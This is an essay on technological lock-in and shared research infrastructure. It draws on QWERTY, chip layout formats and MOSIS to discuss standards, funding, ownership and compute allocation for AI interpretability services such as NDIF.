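The laboratories arrive in random order and at first each picks its own favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one with each choice, like a running count of heads minus tails. Once one format leads by 41, both kinds of laboratory pick it, and its lead can only grow. Arthur shows that this is certain to happen eventually, but that knowing everyone's preferences isn't enough to predict which format will win. The winner depends on accidents, such as which laboratory started its project first.

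The standard formula for random walks gives an average of 41 × 41, or about 1,700, choices before one format takes over. If r were 1 instead of 0.1, a lead of 5 would be enough, and the average would fall to 25 choices. So the more people gain from sharing a format, the sooner one takes over by chance.

A format can become standard even when another would have been better for most laboratories. Suppose each laboratory gets a benefit of 10 + 0.1n from format A and 8 + 0.3n from format B, where n is the number of earlier users of that format. The first laboratory chooses A because 10 is more than 8, and so does every later one. The 101st gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first 100 had chosen B.

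A funder could prevent this cheaply at the start by paying laboratories to choose B. The first would need 2 units, the second 1.7 and so on, for a total of about 8 units before B attracted users without payments. After 100 laboratories had chosen A, the same policy would cost about 246 units. But nobody knows at the start which format to fund, and a funder that guesses wrong causes the lock-in it wanted to avoid.

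The basic model in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, assumes that choices are permanent and that a technology's benefits keep growing as more people adopt it. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if those benefits level off, but that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people may choose a format only because they think others will.

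### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the usual example of lock-in. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys around 1870 because the metal arms that carried the letters kept jamming. The industry settled on QWERTY in the 1890s, even though other machines had by then solved the problem in other ways.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which people first learned on QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had, so each choice of QWERTY encouraged the next. Typists found it hard to unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change theirs cheaply, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system". The main evidence was a 1940s US Navy experiment, in which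 typists retrained on a layout patented by August Dvorak and their faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's keyboard. Their 1996 Reason article, *Typing Errors*, explains what was wrong with the Navy experiment, which Dvorak reportedly ran himself. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, and 18 given more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, and the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hid part of the QWERTY group's improvement.

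A US government study in the 1950s had better controls. Ten typists practiced on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speeds. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of matching skill who were also getting extra training. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of typing contests from the late 1880s in which rival keyboards did well, so QWERTY had real competition.

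Laboratory evidence also supports them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments by Hossain and Morgan, who looked for cases in which participants in a market stayed with an inferior product and found none. But an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't reproduce the years a typist has spent using a layout.

Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, defends David using three studies that David's critics, Liebowitz and Margolis, cite as showing no clear advantage for Dvorak's keyboard. The studies found it 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. Kay argues that an advantage of this size would normally win a market, so something must have protected QWERTY.

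Both sides could be largely right. Someone who types for four hours a day and becomes 5% faster saves about 11 minutes a day. If retraining takes 100 hours, it takes about two years of work to save that much time, and few employers would pay for the retraining when the typist might leave. QWERTY can therefore be both locked in and slightly worse. A much better keyboard would have been worth the retraining, so the effort of switching roughly limits how much a standard can hold its users back. For AI research, the effort of switching therefore matters at least as much as the choice of standard.

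Kay also calculates that QWERTY was about as good a solution to the jamming problem as its designers could have found in 1873. The layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

### CIF, GDSII and OASIS

Chip designers had a similar experience with file formats. CIF, Caltech's open alternative to Calma's secret GDSII format, spread through the universities with MOSIS. But GDSII remained in use, and by 1988 MOSIS accepted it too, along with a format from Perkin-Elmer. Kuan and West report that both companies' formats were still proprietary but no longer secret. MOSIS's design rules later treated CIF and GDSII as interchangeable (MOSIS, 2002).

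GDSII became the industry's standard, and Arthur's model may explain why. Nearly every large chip company had Calma equipment by the end of the 1970s, while CIF's early users were mostly students and academics. GDSII outlived Calma, which disappeared in 1988.

Kuan and West argue that CIF still mattered because it showed that people without a factory could design chips, and because open formats put pressure on the owners of closed ones to open them. An open standard can therefore succeed without everybody using it. For example, an open interface for studying models would succeed if researchers grew so used to it that a developer of closed models published its own internal interface.

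Calma replaced its first format, GDS, with GDSII after only seven years. Tech Design Forums' *From GDSII to Oasis* points out that the next 30 years brought no major change. While Calma controlled the format and sold the machines that used it, it could bring out a new one. Once a whole industry relied on GDSII, replacing it required many companies to switch together.

The semiconductor industry tried to replace its standard file format in 2001, when the files were growing too large. SEMI (2004), the industry's standards body, published a successor called OASIS (Open Artwork System Interchange Standard). It made files roughly ten times smaller, and people expected companies to adopt it quickly. Adoption took much longer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Deployment of OASIS In The Semiconductor Industry*.

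Martin (2011), in *Dawn at the OASIS, Dusk for GDSII*, reports that in a 2010 survey, factories widely used the new OASIS format to process designs they had received, but design companies rarely used it to send designs to them. One early step in preparing the masks needed only new software, which suppliers already updated every quarter, but the next step fed machines that would have cost millions of dollars each to replace. Storage prices were also falling about as fast as the files were growing, so large files cost little more to store than before. The survey came from Mentor Graphics, a design-software company that supported OASIS and so had no reason to understate the format's success.

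By 2022, nearly every large factory and commercial design program could read OASIS, according to Siemens' *Building the bridge between GDS and OASIS* (2022). Many designers still didn't use it. In *OASIS, the successor to GDS* (2022), a discussion among users of the free layout program KLayout, one engineer guessed that 90 to 95% of chip companies still relied on the older GDSII format. Another replied that OASIS had dominated for about a decade in mask data, where files become too large for GDSII. These informal estimates fit the survey. People kept using GDSII despite its inefficiency until it became unworkable.

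Using both OASIS and GDSII does little harm, because programs can convert one into the other. Converting from OASIS to GDSII loses layer names and may split very complicated shapes into simpler ones. Converting from GDSII to OASIS loses details such as the size of text labels. The shapes to be printed nearly always survive either conversion. The textbook *Computer Aids for VLSI Design* explains that a converter can usually translate a drawing one figure at a time. Interpretability files are harder to convert, because a feature, unlike a rectangle, means little without the file that defines it.

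### Did MOSIS tie researchers to its design rules?

MOSIS's design rules stated every length as a multiple of λ. A piece from the Good Science Project mentions a worry that this drew researchers towards chips that fitted those proportions and away from others, but its author thinks the danger was small because MOSIS was a broker and could easily change course.

The 2002 rules show that MOSIS did revise its standard, because factories couldn't shrink every part of a chip at the same rate. Every rule was a multiple of the same λ, so the parts that shrank slowly kept λ large for everything else. MOSIS increased some of the multiples so that λ could be smaller. For one process, λ fell from 0.35 to 0.30 microns. The margin between a transistor and the edge of its well, a specially treated region of the silicon, went from 5λ to 6λ, so it barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.80 microns. But a line 2λ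 wide narrowed from 0.70 to 0.60 microns. MOSIS later revised the rules again for finer processes.

MOSIS also advised designers that a factory's own rules might suit them better than the λ rules if they needed to use every bit of silicon, wanted close control over analog circuits (which handle continuously varying signals), or planned a very large production run. But they would have more rules to learn, and their design would be harder to move to another factory.

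So the rules probably didn't hold back anyone who already knew what they wanted to build. Their effect on students is harder to judge, because nobody can count the chips that students never thought of designing. A student who had learned only λ rules would have found digital chips easier to design than analog ones, and may have chosen a career accordingly.

### Popular models and methods

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, made a similar argument about AI in the 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. Hooker claimed that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of the time rather than because it is better than its rivals. The main example is neural networks, which looked worse than they were for decades because researchers lacked suitable hardware. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but had to wait until GPUs, which companies had developed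 for video games, became fast and easy to program.

Free tools could have the same effect on interpretability. Google DeepMind trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models and released them for free. A student with one GPU can download an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and look for features the same afternoon. To study a model without public autoencoders, the student would first have to train some, so they may well choose Gemma even if another model suits the question better.

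Several of the studies described earlier, including AxBench and the random controls by Korznikov and colleagues, relied on that family of models, but they are not a random sample of the field. The review of 184 papers by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it recorded how capable the models were and not how often each one appeared. It would give the same result for a hundred papers on GPT-2 Small as for a hundred papers spread across fifty different weak models.

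A better count would record every model in every paper and calculate

effective number of models = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

If half of all studies used GPT-2 Small, 30% used Gemma 2 2B and 20% used a Llama model, the effective number of models would be 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) ≈ 2.6. The field would be about as concentrated as if it split its work equally among two or three models.

That would show clustering but not its cause. Researchers could look for the cause using Gemma 3, because Google DeepMind released the models several months before their autoencoders. If the tools attract the research, the number of papers on Gemma 3 should have risen after the autoencoders came out, compared with papers on similar models without autoencoders.

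It is useful for some studies to use the same model, because researchers can compare new results with earlier ones, but those studies can also share the same mistake. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any given model is odd in a way that makes a method look better than it is. If every study of the method uses one model, there is a 20% chance that all of them are misleading. If the studies cover five unrelated models, the chance that all five are misleading is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Real models are less independent than that, because developers copy one another's designs and train on much of the same text, but using even two or three models from different developers would help.

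This kind of variety can be cheap. At the $36 per autoencoder estimated earlier, a group could train one for each of ten small models for $360. The set would be far less thorough than Google DeepMind's collection, but enough for a first check of whether a finding holds in other models.

Formats can also favour particular methods. Neuronpedia's graph format requires a feature number, a layer and a token position for every node. This works for explanations made up of separate features, but a researcher might find that a model represents a quantity, such as a date, as a position along a curve that runs through many features. The format has no natural place for the curve, so the researcher would have to cut it into pieces or publish it in another form that other people's tools wouldn't read.

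So far, though, researchers have been fairly willing to change methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders despite having invested heavily in them. This suggests that lock-in to the method is weak, at least for people with the money and staff to try something else. Switching is harder for a student whose supervisor, course and software all assume autoencoders.

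### Does AI change too fast for standards?

Common interfaces let separate organizations work on separate parts of a problem. Kuan and West cite Colfer and Baldwin, who reviewed 142 studies and found that this arrangement was most common and most efficient where technology and its complexity changed slowly. Some car makers tried dividing their work this way and then went back to doing it together. When the parts keep changing, a team that controls all of them can redesign them together, while separate organizations have to renegotiate the interface each time.

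In a fast-changing field like AI, whether a common standard keeps working seems to depend less on how quickly the whole field changes than on how quickly the things exchanged through the standard change. Chip factories went from lines several microns wide to 0.18 microns in about two decades, and the CIF layout format still worked because a chip was still a stack of flat patterns.

Economists call a good place to put an interface a "thin crossing point". Kuan and West take the term from Baldwin, who uses it for a boundary that only a few simple things have to cross, because each side can keep most of its information to itself. The boundary between drawing a chip and printing it was thin because the designer sent only shapes, and the factory didn't need to know what the circuit was for.

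By this test, some parts of AI research are ready for a standard and others are not:

| What crosses the interface | How much it has changed | Case for a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent to a model and returned by it | little, apart from the addition of images and tools | strong |
| Activations after each layer | fairly little in transformers, more in newer designs | fairly strong |
| Records of how an evaluation ran | steadily, as agents take on longer tasks | moderate, with room for new fields |
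| Units of explanation, such as features | a lot, from neurons to autoencoder features to transcoders | weak |

A standard would be most convenient for the last row, because researchers most want to build on one another's explanations. But they also know least about what the right units are there.

Changes to tools have probably hurt interpretability researchers more than a lack of change has. Recent changes to NNsight, TransformerLens and Hugging Face's library could all break old experiments. Many researchers might have been better off with a slightly worse interface that stayed the same for five years.

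### Ways to limit lock-in

The simplest precaution is to standardize less. Each field that a format requires might exclude a new kind of result that lacks it. A cautious format for interpretability would require the exact model and version, the place in the model, the input text and the numbers, because other researchers need these whatever theory they work from. It would make labels, feature numbers and links between features optional. A format this narrow is less convenient, since two files that follow it may still have little in common.

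Version numbers make it easier to correct mistakes. MOSIS attached a technology code to each layout file so its software could identify the layers and rules the designer had used. Adding a version field to Neuronpedia's graph format now would take almost no work. But old versions stay in use, and each version a format supports makes more work for the people who write tools. In 2002, MOSIS still accepted several separate layers for electrical contacts because older designs used them, although the factory needed only one.

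Converters weaken lock-in more than any other remedy, as a small change to Arthur's model shows. Suppose a converter lets users of one format get 90% of the benefit of files in the other. The advantage of being in the majority then falls to a tenth of its size, as if r were 0.01 instead of 0.1. A laboratory that prefers A by 4 units would give it up only if B led by more than 400 users. The average number of choices before one format takes over rises from about 1,700 to about 160,000, far more than the field is likely to make. Coding agents have made converters much easier to write, so lock-in to a file format should worry AI researchers less than it worried chip designers.

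The 90% figure is optimistic for files that become useless if the converter drops a single number, such as an autoencoder's scaling factor. People who write converters should therefore convert a file to the new format and back, then check that it still gives the same results on a few example texts.

Researchers also need a way to bypass the common standard. Chip designers using MOSIS could follow a factory's own rules instead, and users of nnterp can still use the original names for a model's parts. Ideally, stored results would include all the activations, but these take up too much space. It is usually enough to keep the exact model, prompts, settings and code, so that someone with a new theory can produce the activations again. This works only as long as somebody still hosts the model.

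Finally, a standard's maintainers can set a date for reviewing it. The Good Science Project notes that MOSIS still exists, long after the conditions that led to it have passed, and that some people may see this as a reason to end such programmes automatically. Automatic expiry suits a grant better than a file format, because people will still need to read the old files. A review could instead draw 20 recent results at random from good papers, including some that didn't use the format, and ask their authors to store the results in that format. If the format can't hold five of the 20 without losing something important, it needs a new version. The papers that didn't use the format are the most informative, since their authors may have avoided it because their results didn't fit.

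## Who pays for shared infrastructure, and who controls it?

A shared service makes each experiment cheaper, but someone still has to pay its full cost every year, mostly for users who have little money. Whoever pays can also influence who can use the service and what it offers.

### MOSIS after DARPA

MOSIS received about $9 million in a 12-month period in 1987–88. According to the Good Science Project, 74.3% of its expenses went to fabrication, 13.1% to salaries and 11.4% to ISI's overhead. Even dismissing the entire staff would have saved only about an eighth of those expenses, so there was little room to cut costs.

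MOSIS no longer suited DARPA, which preferred riskier research, but it was too useful to close. Selling it would not have helped, because public money paid for 98% of its customers, and a private owner would have lost nearly all of them if the same agencies stopped paying. The government instead moved MOSIS into a more ordinary part of the defence budget. Defence contractors mostly got their chips free, while other companies paid full price. Some chip makers resented MOSIS for helping possible future competitors, and some officials thought that companies paying full price were still getting years of publicly funded know-how for free.

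That support ended in the late 1990s. The Good Science Project gives the year as 1998, but USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005) says DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) funded student chips until 1996. Both dates may be right, because the student programme was only part of MOSIS.

MOSIS then paid for the student programme itself. Its director, César Piña, compared a production run to a bus that leaves on time whether or not it is full, with students in the empty seats. The silicon would otherwise have gone to waste, so the programme mainly required one or two weeks of staff time per run, mostly to answer students' questions. In 2003 MOSIS made between 850 and 890 student chips this way (USC Viterbi's figures are slightly inconsistent). They would have cost $6.7 million at market prices, or nearly $8,000 each, though few students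 would have bought them at that price. The scheme worked only while paying customers took up most of the space on each run.

Defence money returned in late 2023 with MOSIS 2.0, which belongs to one of eight regional hubs in a Defense Department programme. Besides wafers, it shares equipment and expertise across university laboratories and defence factories. Lee, in *MOSIS 2.0's First Year*, describes a test for the defence company Northrop Grumman that took two weeks to arrange instead of months, because the partners had already signed the legal agreements. The service aims to support itself within a few years on revenue of $20 million a year, twice the peak revenue of the original MOSIS. That was still a target in July 2026, when James (2026), in *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*, reported a deal giving customers a route from shared runs to full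 production.

### What happened to Efabless's users

Efabless, a private company that sold places on shared wafers, closed without warning in early 2025. Halfacree reports in *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble* that less than a month before, an executive had promised "a bright future" and counted 50 academic institutions among its users. A funding round that the company expected to complete had fallen through.

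The closure stranded customers of Tiny Tapeout, a separate company that packs many small designs onto one chip, for as little as $100 each. It had three runs under way with Efabless. Tiny Tapeout (2025) explains what became of them:

| Run | Stage when Efabless closed | Outcome by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | chips made, awaiting packaging | a successor company bought the chips, and 200 reached Tiny Tapeout |
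| 9 | at the factory | unlikely ever to be finished |
| 10 | not yet at the factory | cancelled |

Tiny Tapeout moved most of the designs from all three runs to IHP, a German chip maker, and the packaged chips arrived in February 2026. German public money paid for the IHP run, on condition that nobody sold the chips or sent them outside the EU and Switzerland, so designers could only borrow them. Customers elsewhere could get a free place on a later run.

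The move to IHP was possible because most of the designs were digital. Their designers had described them in a standard language, so software could translate them into a layout for a different factory. An analog designer draws the layout for one factory's process and has to redo much of that work to switch factories.

Two replacements for Efabless soon appeared. ChipFoundry restarted the old service, but makes chips only if customers fill at least half the places on a run. Otherwise it postpones the run, which protects the company from losses but makes users wait. The other, wafer.space, charged $7,000 for 1,000 chips, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space*. That is only $7 a chip, but a student who needs two would still have to pay for all 1,000. Competition restored the service fairly quickly, though public money rescued many of the stranded designs.

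### NDIF's budget

NSF announced a $9 million grant for NDIF in 2024. HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists a term of 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF had committed $6.2 million of the money by August 2025.

MOSIS received $9 million in a single year, when a dollar bought about two and a half times as much as it does today. In today's money, that is about ten times NDIF's average annual budget of $2.25 million.

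NDIF also seems to spend its money differently. Renting its eight H200 GPUs all year at the $3 an hour assumed earlier would cost

8 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $210,000

or less than a tenth of the yearly average. Most of the grant presumably pays for people. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager alongside five professors, and the grant also covers a national training programme. MOSIS could save money in a bad year by ordering fewer wafers, but a service that consists mostly of salaries has to let go of the engineers who know how it works.

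Larger models would change this balance. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2 bytes per weight would take 75 GPUs and cost about $2 million a year, nearly as much as everything NDIF does now. Rounding the weights to half a byte would reduce the cost to about $500,000.

NSF does not appear to have announced a successor to the grant. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would be in their second year when the money runs out in April 2028. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also thank Open Philanthropy and other private donors for supporting some of the researchers, but nothing suggests that these donors would pay for the whole service.

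### The National AI Research Resource

NDIF's most obvious future home is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which NSF gives American researchers computing time, data and models from public agencies and companies. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to GovExec (2026). NSF has instead decided to make it permanent, and in September 2026 awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with a partner in Texas. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators, and lists interpretability among NAIRR's goals.

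NAIRR already supports NDIF, but the new award won't by itself keep NDIF going. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award pays for coordination and user support, not research or hardware. NAIRR could find GPUs for NDIF among its partners, but somebody else would probably have to pay the engineers. Competition for public money is also growing. The National Academies' *Future Directions for NSF’s Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* warns that the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment.

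Europe has plenty of general computing but little like NDIF, which lets researchers alter models it has already loaded. Researchers using supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland and MareNostrum 5 in Spain have to set up a model themselves, as do British researchers who get time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. HammerHAI, a German "AI Factory", will offer computing for training and running models. The closest equivalent to NDIF is eDIF, the NDIF-compatible service in Ansbach. Heithoff and colleagues reported in 2025 that the participating institutions would keep its server running for selected users. They were still looking for money to expand it.

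### Who maintains the tools

The software costs much less than the hardware, but someone has to keep repairing it as other programs change.

| Tool | What it does | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| NNsight | reads and changes activations, locally or through NDIF | NDIF's engineers |
| TransformerLens | gives the parts of different models common names | Jonah Larson, as primary maintainer |
| SAELens | trains and loads sparse autoencoders | Joseph Bloom and David Chanin |
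| Inspect | runs evaluations and records them | the UK AI Security Institute |
| Transformers | supplies the model code that NNsight and TransformerLens wrap | Hugging Face, a company |

TransformerLens and SAELens each depend heavily on one or two people. If those people left, the code would stay online, but the next big change to the Transformers library could break it, as version 4.54 broke many experiments. Coding agents make such repairs easier, but someone still has to notice a silent error and decide what the right behaviour is.

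NNsight has paid engineers because the grant that funds NDIF also covers the library, so both would lose their main funding in 2028. A separate maintenance fund could pay two full-time engineers for less than a fifth of NDIF's average yearly funding, assuming $200,000 each per year. They could look after several libraries, including ones whose maintainers have moved on.

### Four possible owners

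A government, a university, an AI company or an independent non-profit could own a service for studying models. Each has typical strengths and weaknesses:

| Owner | Stability | Neutrality | Security | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | can last decades, but one decision can end it | no product to protect, but favours its own country | can meet strict standards | slow to buy and hire |
| University | lasts as long as its grants | good, though its own research may come first | harder, with many students and visitors | moderate |
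| AI company | well funded, but can withdraw when it likes | poor for research on its own or rivals' models | strongest, since it already guards weights | fast |
| Independent non-profit | depends on a few donors or contracts | good, unless one donor dominates | depends on its budget | fast while small |

A non-profit isn't necessarily safe from politics. The US government created one called Natcast to run a national semiconductor centre and promised it about $7.4 billion. In August 2025 the Commerce Secretary shut it down with two weeks' notice, as Goetzel recounts. Natcast was legally separate from the government but had no other large source of money. An endowment covering even two years of salaries would have given its staff and users time to make other arrangements.

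MOSIS avoided some of these weaknesses by dividing the work. The government paid, private factories made the chips, and ISI ran the service. ISI belonged to a university but was funded by contracts and could organize production like a company. Researchers trusted it partly because only ISI held the electronic version of their designs, and a factory could hardly reconstruct that version from the masks. NDIF divides the work similarly. NSF pays, Northeastern runs the service, and Illinois supplies the machines.

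That arrangement seems best for open-weight models, where the weights need little protection and the main danger is that funding runs out. Closed models are harder, because the developer can store the weights most safely but is the least neutral judge of who should study them. A developer could keep the model on its own machines while an outside committee chose the researchers. This would also remove one of the ways companies can now put pressure on embedded evaluators. The developer would still control the hardware and could end the arrangement, unless a contract or law prevented it.

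In his 2024 memo, Bau also calls for neutral hosts and proposes NDIF, the NSF-funded service, as the first. A host that stores one developer's weights and another firm's training data has to keep each company from getting the other's material. That requires more security than NDIF needs for models that anyone can download.

### Sharing out scarce time

A free service usually attracts more work than it can do at once, so it needs a rule for who goes first.

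**Queues.** The Ansbach service ran requests in order of arrival. This is simple and requires no judgement about whose research is better, but it favours whoever sends the most requests. If one researcher's coding agent submits 1,000 half-second requests and a student then submits one, the student waits more than eight minutes. If the service instead takes turns between users, the student waits about half a second, and the agent's work finishes only half a second later. Taking turns works only if people can't easily open extra accounts, and one very long request can still block everyone. Heithoff and colleagues planned quotas and reserved time slots to deal with heavy use.

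**Peer review.** NAIRR accepts proposals of under three pages at any time, and at least two reviewers read each one in roughly monthly rounds (NAIRR Pilot, 2025). This suits large projects with a clear plan, but it favours people who write good proposals and is a poor way to allocate computing time for an afternoon's exploration. If a proposal takes ten hours to write and two to review, and each hour is worth $50, the process costs $600. That would pay for 200 GPU-hours, or about a day on NDIF's largest machine. For any smaller request, the process would cost more than the computing.

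After the review, a committee with a representative from every provider matches successful proposals to resources. The providers can help with this because they know what their machines can do. But NAIRR's partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, so a company could be present when the committee decides who gets the company's donated resources. A safety researcher whose work might embarrass that company would have reason to prefer a public provider.

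Charging users discourages waste and brings in money, but it favours the groups that need help least. MOSIS reduced this advantage by charging companies the full price while agencies paid for most academics. A host could also give every group the same number of free credits each month and require more credits for jobs run at busy times. Groups would then have a reason to run large jobs at night, and rich groups couldn't simply outbid the rest.

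MOSIS's practice of giving students unused wafer space would work even better on a GPU service, because an idle loaded model costs almost as much as a busy one. NDIF could let students run long experiments when its machines are idle and pause them when someone else sends a request. A sensible system would use turn-taking for short experiments, review for projects that need a machine for days, and idle time for everything else.

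### One host or several

A single host can exclude people without meaning to. NDIF requires a US affiliation, which excludes researchers in Brazil or India who have no American partner. Similarly, the chips from Tiny Tapeout's rescue stayed in Europe because the funding was German.

A host also influences research by choosing which models to keep loaded. Suppose a machine has room for one large model, and 60 groups want model A while 40 want model B. If the host always loads the more popular one, the 40 groups can't use the machine to study B. The next papers will then be about A, so newcomers will ask for A too. Loading B 40% of the time would make everyone wait, but research on both models could continue.

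The two models that NDIF kept loaded in June 2026, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, date from 2024. Another public US service, the National Research Platform, offers Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. The Holland Computing Center at the University of Nebraska lists it as running on eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in all. NDIF's largest machine has 1,128 GB, so memory alone doesn't explain why NDIF keeps older, smaller models loaded. The National Research Platform handles only ordinary text requests, and adapting a new model for experiments on its internals may take more work. NDIF also loads other models on request, but researchers probably make more use of the ones already loaded.

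A second host would offer different models. Heithoff and colleagues want to offer smaller European ones, such as Teuken from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, which an American service has little reason to host.

Having several hosts also protects users against closure, if the hosts don't all depend on the same funder. If each of three hosts has a 20% chance of closing within some period, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that all three close is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three depend on NSF grants and a budget cut would close them together, the chance is still close to 20%. A European host with European funding therefore adds more protection than a second American host with the same funder as the first.

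The drawback of splitting hardware among hosts is that the largest models become harder to run. Three hosts with 1,500 GB of GPU memory each could all hold a 405-billion-weight model. A 3-trillion-weight model needs 3,000 GB at 1 byte per weight, so it would fit on a single host with all 4,500 GB but not on any of the three. At 2 bytes per weight it needs 6,000 GB, which is too much even for the single host. Two or three hosts are therefore probably better than ten. They could all keep one or two common reference models loaded and divide the larger models between them.

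Researchers can move an experiment from one host to another only if it gives the same result on both. Even if every host uses NNsight, results may differ because hosts have different versions of the software or round the same model's weights differently. Hosts would also have to accept one another's users, which is easier to arrange before an emergency, judging by MOSIS 2.0's ready-made agreements. Every few months, each host could rerun 20 recent experiments from another and publish any differences in the results. Researchers would then know which experiments they could move if NDIF's funding ended in 2028.
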